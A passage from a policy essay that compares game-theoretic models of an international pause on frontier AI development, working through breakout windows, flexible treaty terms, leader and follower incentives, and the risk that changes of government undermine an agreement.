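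Gan's results also depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but after the 36-month pause ends, the leader still reaches the final milestone first. Overtaking is decisive only if the temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it militarily. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

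The result also changes if governments believe the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's model, which puts the risk at 2.3 percent under cooperation and 80 percent in a race. A race would then be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than retaliate by resuming development, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and both countries support the agreement only from then until month 10.4. If the race carries a 28 percent risk instead, they support the agreement for only about three days, because cooperation is worth less to them. Greater perceived risk therefore makes cooperation more valuable, but too much can keep the threat of retaliation from being credible.

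### What flexible terms do to the necessary window

Gan doesn't apply this condition to permits, price ceilings or escape clauses. The figures below are new calculations using Gan's formula and payoffs, not results from the paper.

A flexible term raises C if it lowers the cost of compliance, and reduces C if it allows extra training that makes a catastrophe more likely. Cutting the cost of compliance from 0.2 to 0.1 raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. If the cost stays at 0.2 but the risk of catastrophe under cooperation rises from 10 to 15 percent, C falls to 0.85 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.35.

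| Effect of the flexible term | C | Window needed | Approximate last month of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 6.9 months | 19 |
| Saves 0.1 | 2.60 | 5.4 months | 26 |
| Adds 5 points of risk | 2.35 | 9.8 months | 8 |
| Saves 0.1 and adds 5 points of risk | 2.45 | 7.8 months | 15 |
| Saves 0.1 and adds 3.3 points of risk | 2.50 | 6.9 months | 19 |

Under cooperation each country has 3 at stake, 1 for survival and 2 for its half of strategic control, so each percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.03. About 3.3 points of added risk therefore cancel out a saving of 0.1.

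In dollars, the savings from permit trading look small next to the losses from a catastrophe. In the running example, free trading saves the two developers $3.92 billion a year, or about $11.8 billion over three years. If each government values what it would lose in a catastrophe at $30 trillion, roughly one year of American output, the three-year saving would justify an added risk of catastrophe of at most about 1 in 5,000, and no inspector could show that a flexible term stayed within that limit.

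A government that values safety so highly hardly needs the savings to join. The savings matter more to a government like B in the first invented example, which valued the safety from joint restraint at only $10 billion a year. Flexible terms are therefore most useful for attracting states that take the danger least seriously, and those states are also the most likely to ask for terms that increase the danger.

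The table changes only C, but flexible terms could also affect the rest of the formula.

If the extra metering for a permit market raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 28 percent, it would cancel the benefit of a 0.1 saving.

A model trained under an escape clause would give a state that later cheated a better starting point. If this raised the reward for a breakout, T, from 3.2 to 3.4, the increase would almost exactly offset the same saving.

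Extra training could shorten the actual response window by bringing the follower closer to the leader. The saving reduces the window needed by about a month and a half, so it helps only if the actual window shrinks by less than that.

If the follower saved 0.1 by selling permits but its expected share of control fell from 50 to 45 percent, the necessary window would lengthen slightly, to 7.2 months.

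If a flexible term reduces the burden of pausing even while the rival cheats, it also raises S. A reduction of 0.1 raises S from 0.6 to 0.7. Racing still has the higher payoff, though by a smaller margin, so the threat to resume development remains credible.

The calculation is also biased against escape clauses. In Gan's game, a country's costs never change unexpectedly, so the calculation leaves out the sudden crises that such clauses are meant for.

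Because its payoffs are invented, the exercise can't show that any particular flexible term is worth having. It does suggest that negotiators should ask anyone proposing such a term to estimate its savings, added risk and effect on monitoring costs together, because a loss on one can easily cancel a gain on another.

### Three other models

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler test. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let V be the value of winning, q the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the first country to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

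V × (1 − q) × P < 1.

With V at 1.5 and q at 10 percent, the agreement is stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 50 percent because the other side can respond almost at once. If winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56 percent, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to dominate. Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chances if q exceeds 1/V. Their own formula gives 1 − 1/V instead, which favours cooperation by lowering the threshold in the example from 67 percent to 33 percent.

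In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, each state will pause as long as the other does. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. Between those figures, whether the states pause depends on whether they trust each other to do so.

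These thresholds fall if winning matters less or the outcome of the race is less certain. If the loser received 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds would be about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the disaster as more damaging, and cite the safety summits and the 2023 US executive order. But the United States has since revoked that order, so governments can also come to see the disaster as less damaging.

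Unlike Gan's game, the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. Two countries that both hold back receive 5 each, whereas a country that races alone receives only 3, because winning is dangerous and the rival may respond with force. Neither country then wants to cheat if it trusts the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. If governments see AI this way, inspections mainly have to reassure each one that the others are complying, but if they see it as Gan does, inspections also have to deter cheating.

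Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that restraint can hold even without a treaty. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high, and either outcome can hold in between. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its latest models until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An agreement to disclose internal capabilities might therefore help even without a cap.

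### When one side is ahead

Models of unequal rivals differ on which country will refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie think a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. But at their example values, a race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 from cooperating. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent or received a concession worth at least 0.08. The follower could make that concession and still do better than in a race, which would be worth only 0.27 to it.

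The formulas of Roussel and colleagues suggest instead that the follower is harder to persuade. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when both pause, it will join a pause to avoid almost any disaster, even a mild one. The follower will join only if the disaster is more than 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two countries are equals. The follower is also harder to persuade in Gan's game. If the leader expects 60 percent of strategic control instead of 50, both countries support the agreement only until month 2.9.

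The models' results differ because the agreements they describe distribute power differently. Aarne and Petrie assume a roughly equal balance of power, which takes away the leader's advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries that pause keep their original chances of winning, so the leader gives up little and the follower loses its chance to overtake by rushing. In Gan's version with unequal control, the agreement also preserves the leader's larger share.

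| | Gan | Aarne and Petrie | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of power under the agreement | Same shares as in an open race | Roughly equal | Same chances as before |
| Role of inspections | Catch a breakout in time, at a cost | Reduce a cheat's chance of winning | None |
| Condition for cooperation in the main example | A response window of at least 6.89 months | A cheat's chance of winning below 74% | Disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good |
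| Harder country to persuade | Follower | Leader | Follower |

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees the same difficulty in Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. The plan would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman argues that better verification can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

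This objection is partly right. If a country expects to gain more from racing than from the agreement, inspections can't make up the difference, but side payments, such as a larger share of the permits, sometimes can.

### When governments change

All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party has to win elections, which can lead it to favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. Friedman points out that an American president can't put a treaty into effect alone. The Senate has to consent to a formal treaty, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and private companies own the data centres. Beijing can direct companies more easily, but it would struggle to accept independent audits and outside limits on the Communist Party's discretion. It might also prefer weaker AI under its own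 control to stronger AI under joint supervision.

Changes of government are a particular danger because cooperation depends on how risky each government thinks a race is, as well as on chips. Suppose a new government in Gan's example thought that a race carried a 30 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 percent. Racing would then be worth 1.3 to it instead of 1.0, and the necessary window would rise from 6.9 to 10.3 months. The new government would stop supporting the agreement less than six months into the pause, even though its rival had complied.

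Finke also argues that governments that believe more strongly in the danger should be more willing to sign, because they would care less about sovereignty and accept more intrusive inspections, as many did under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke assumes that the parties to a compute treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but few governments have behaved that way so far.

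According to Friedman, Plan A's authors each give it between a 3 and a 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz responds "Not with that attitude" to the claim that neither government would ever agree, and argues that political ideas often look naive until the reasons for them become compelling. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls an agreement impossible, but it doesn't help negotiators decide what the agreement should contain.

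Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, withdrawal periods, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Barrett gives similar advice on climate. He would write separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries and enforce each in the way that suits it best, because a single treaty covering all of them is only as strong as its least enforceable part. If governments did the same for compute, a limit on the largest training runs could stay in force even if a separate permit market failed.
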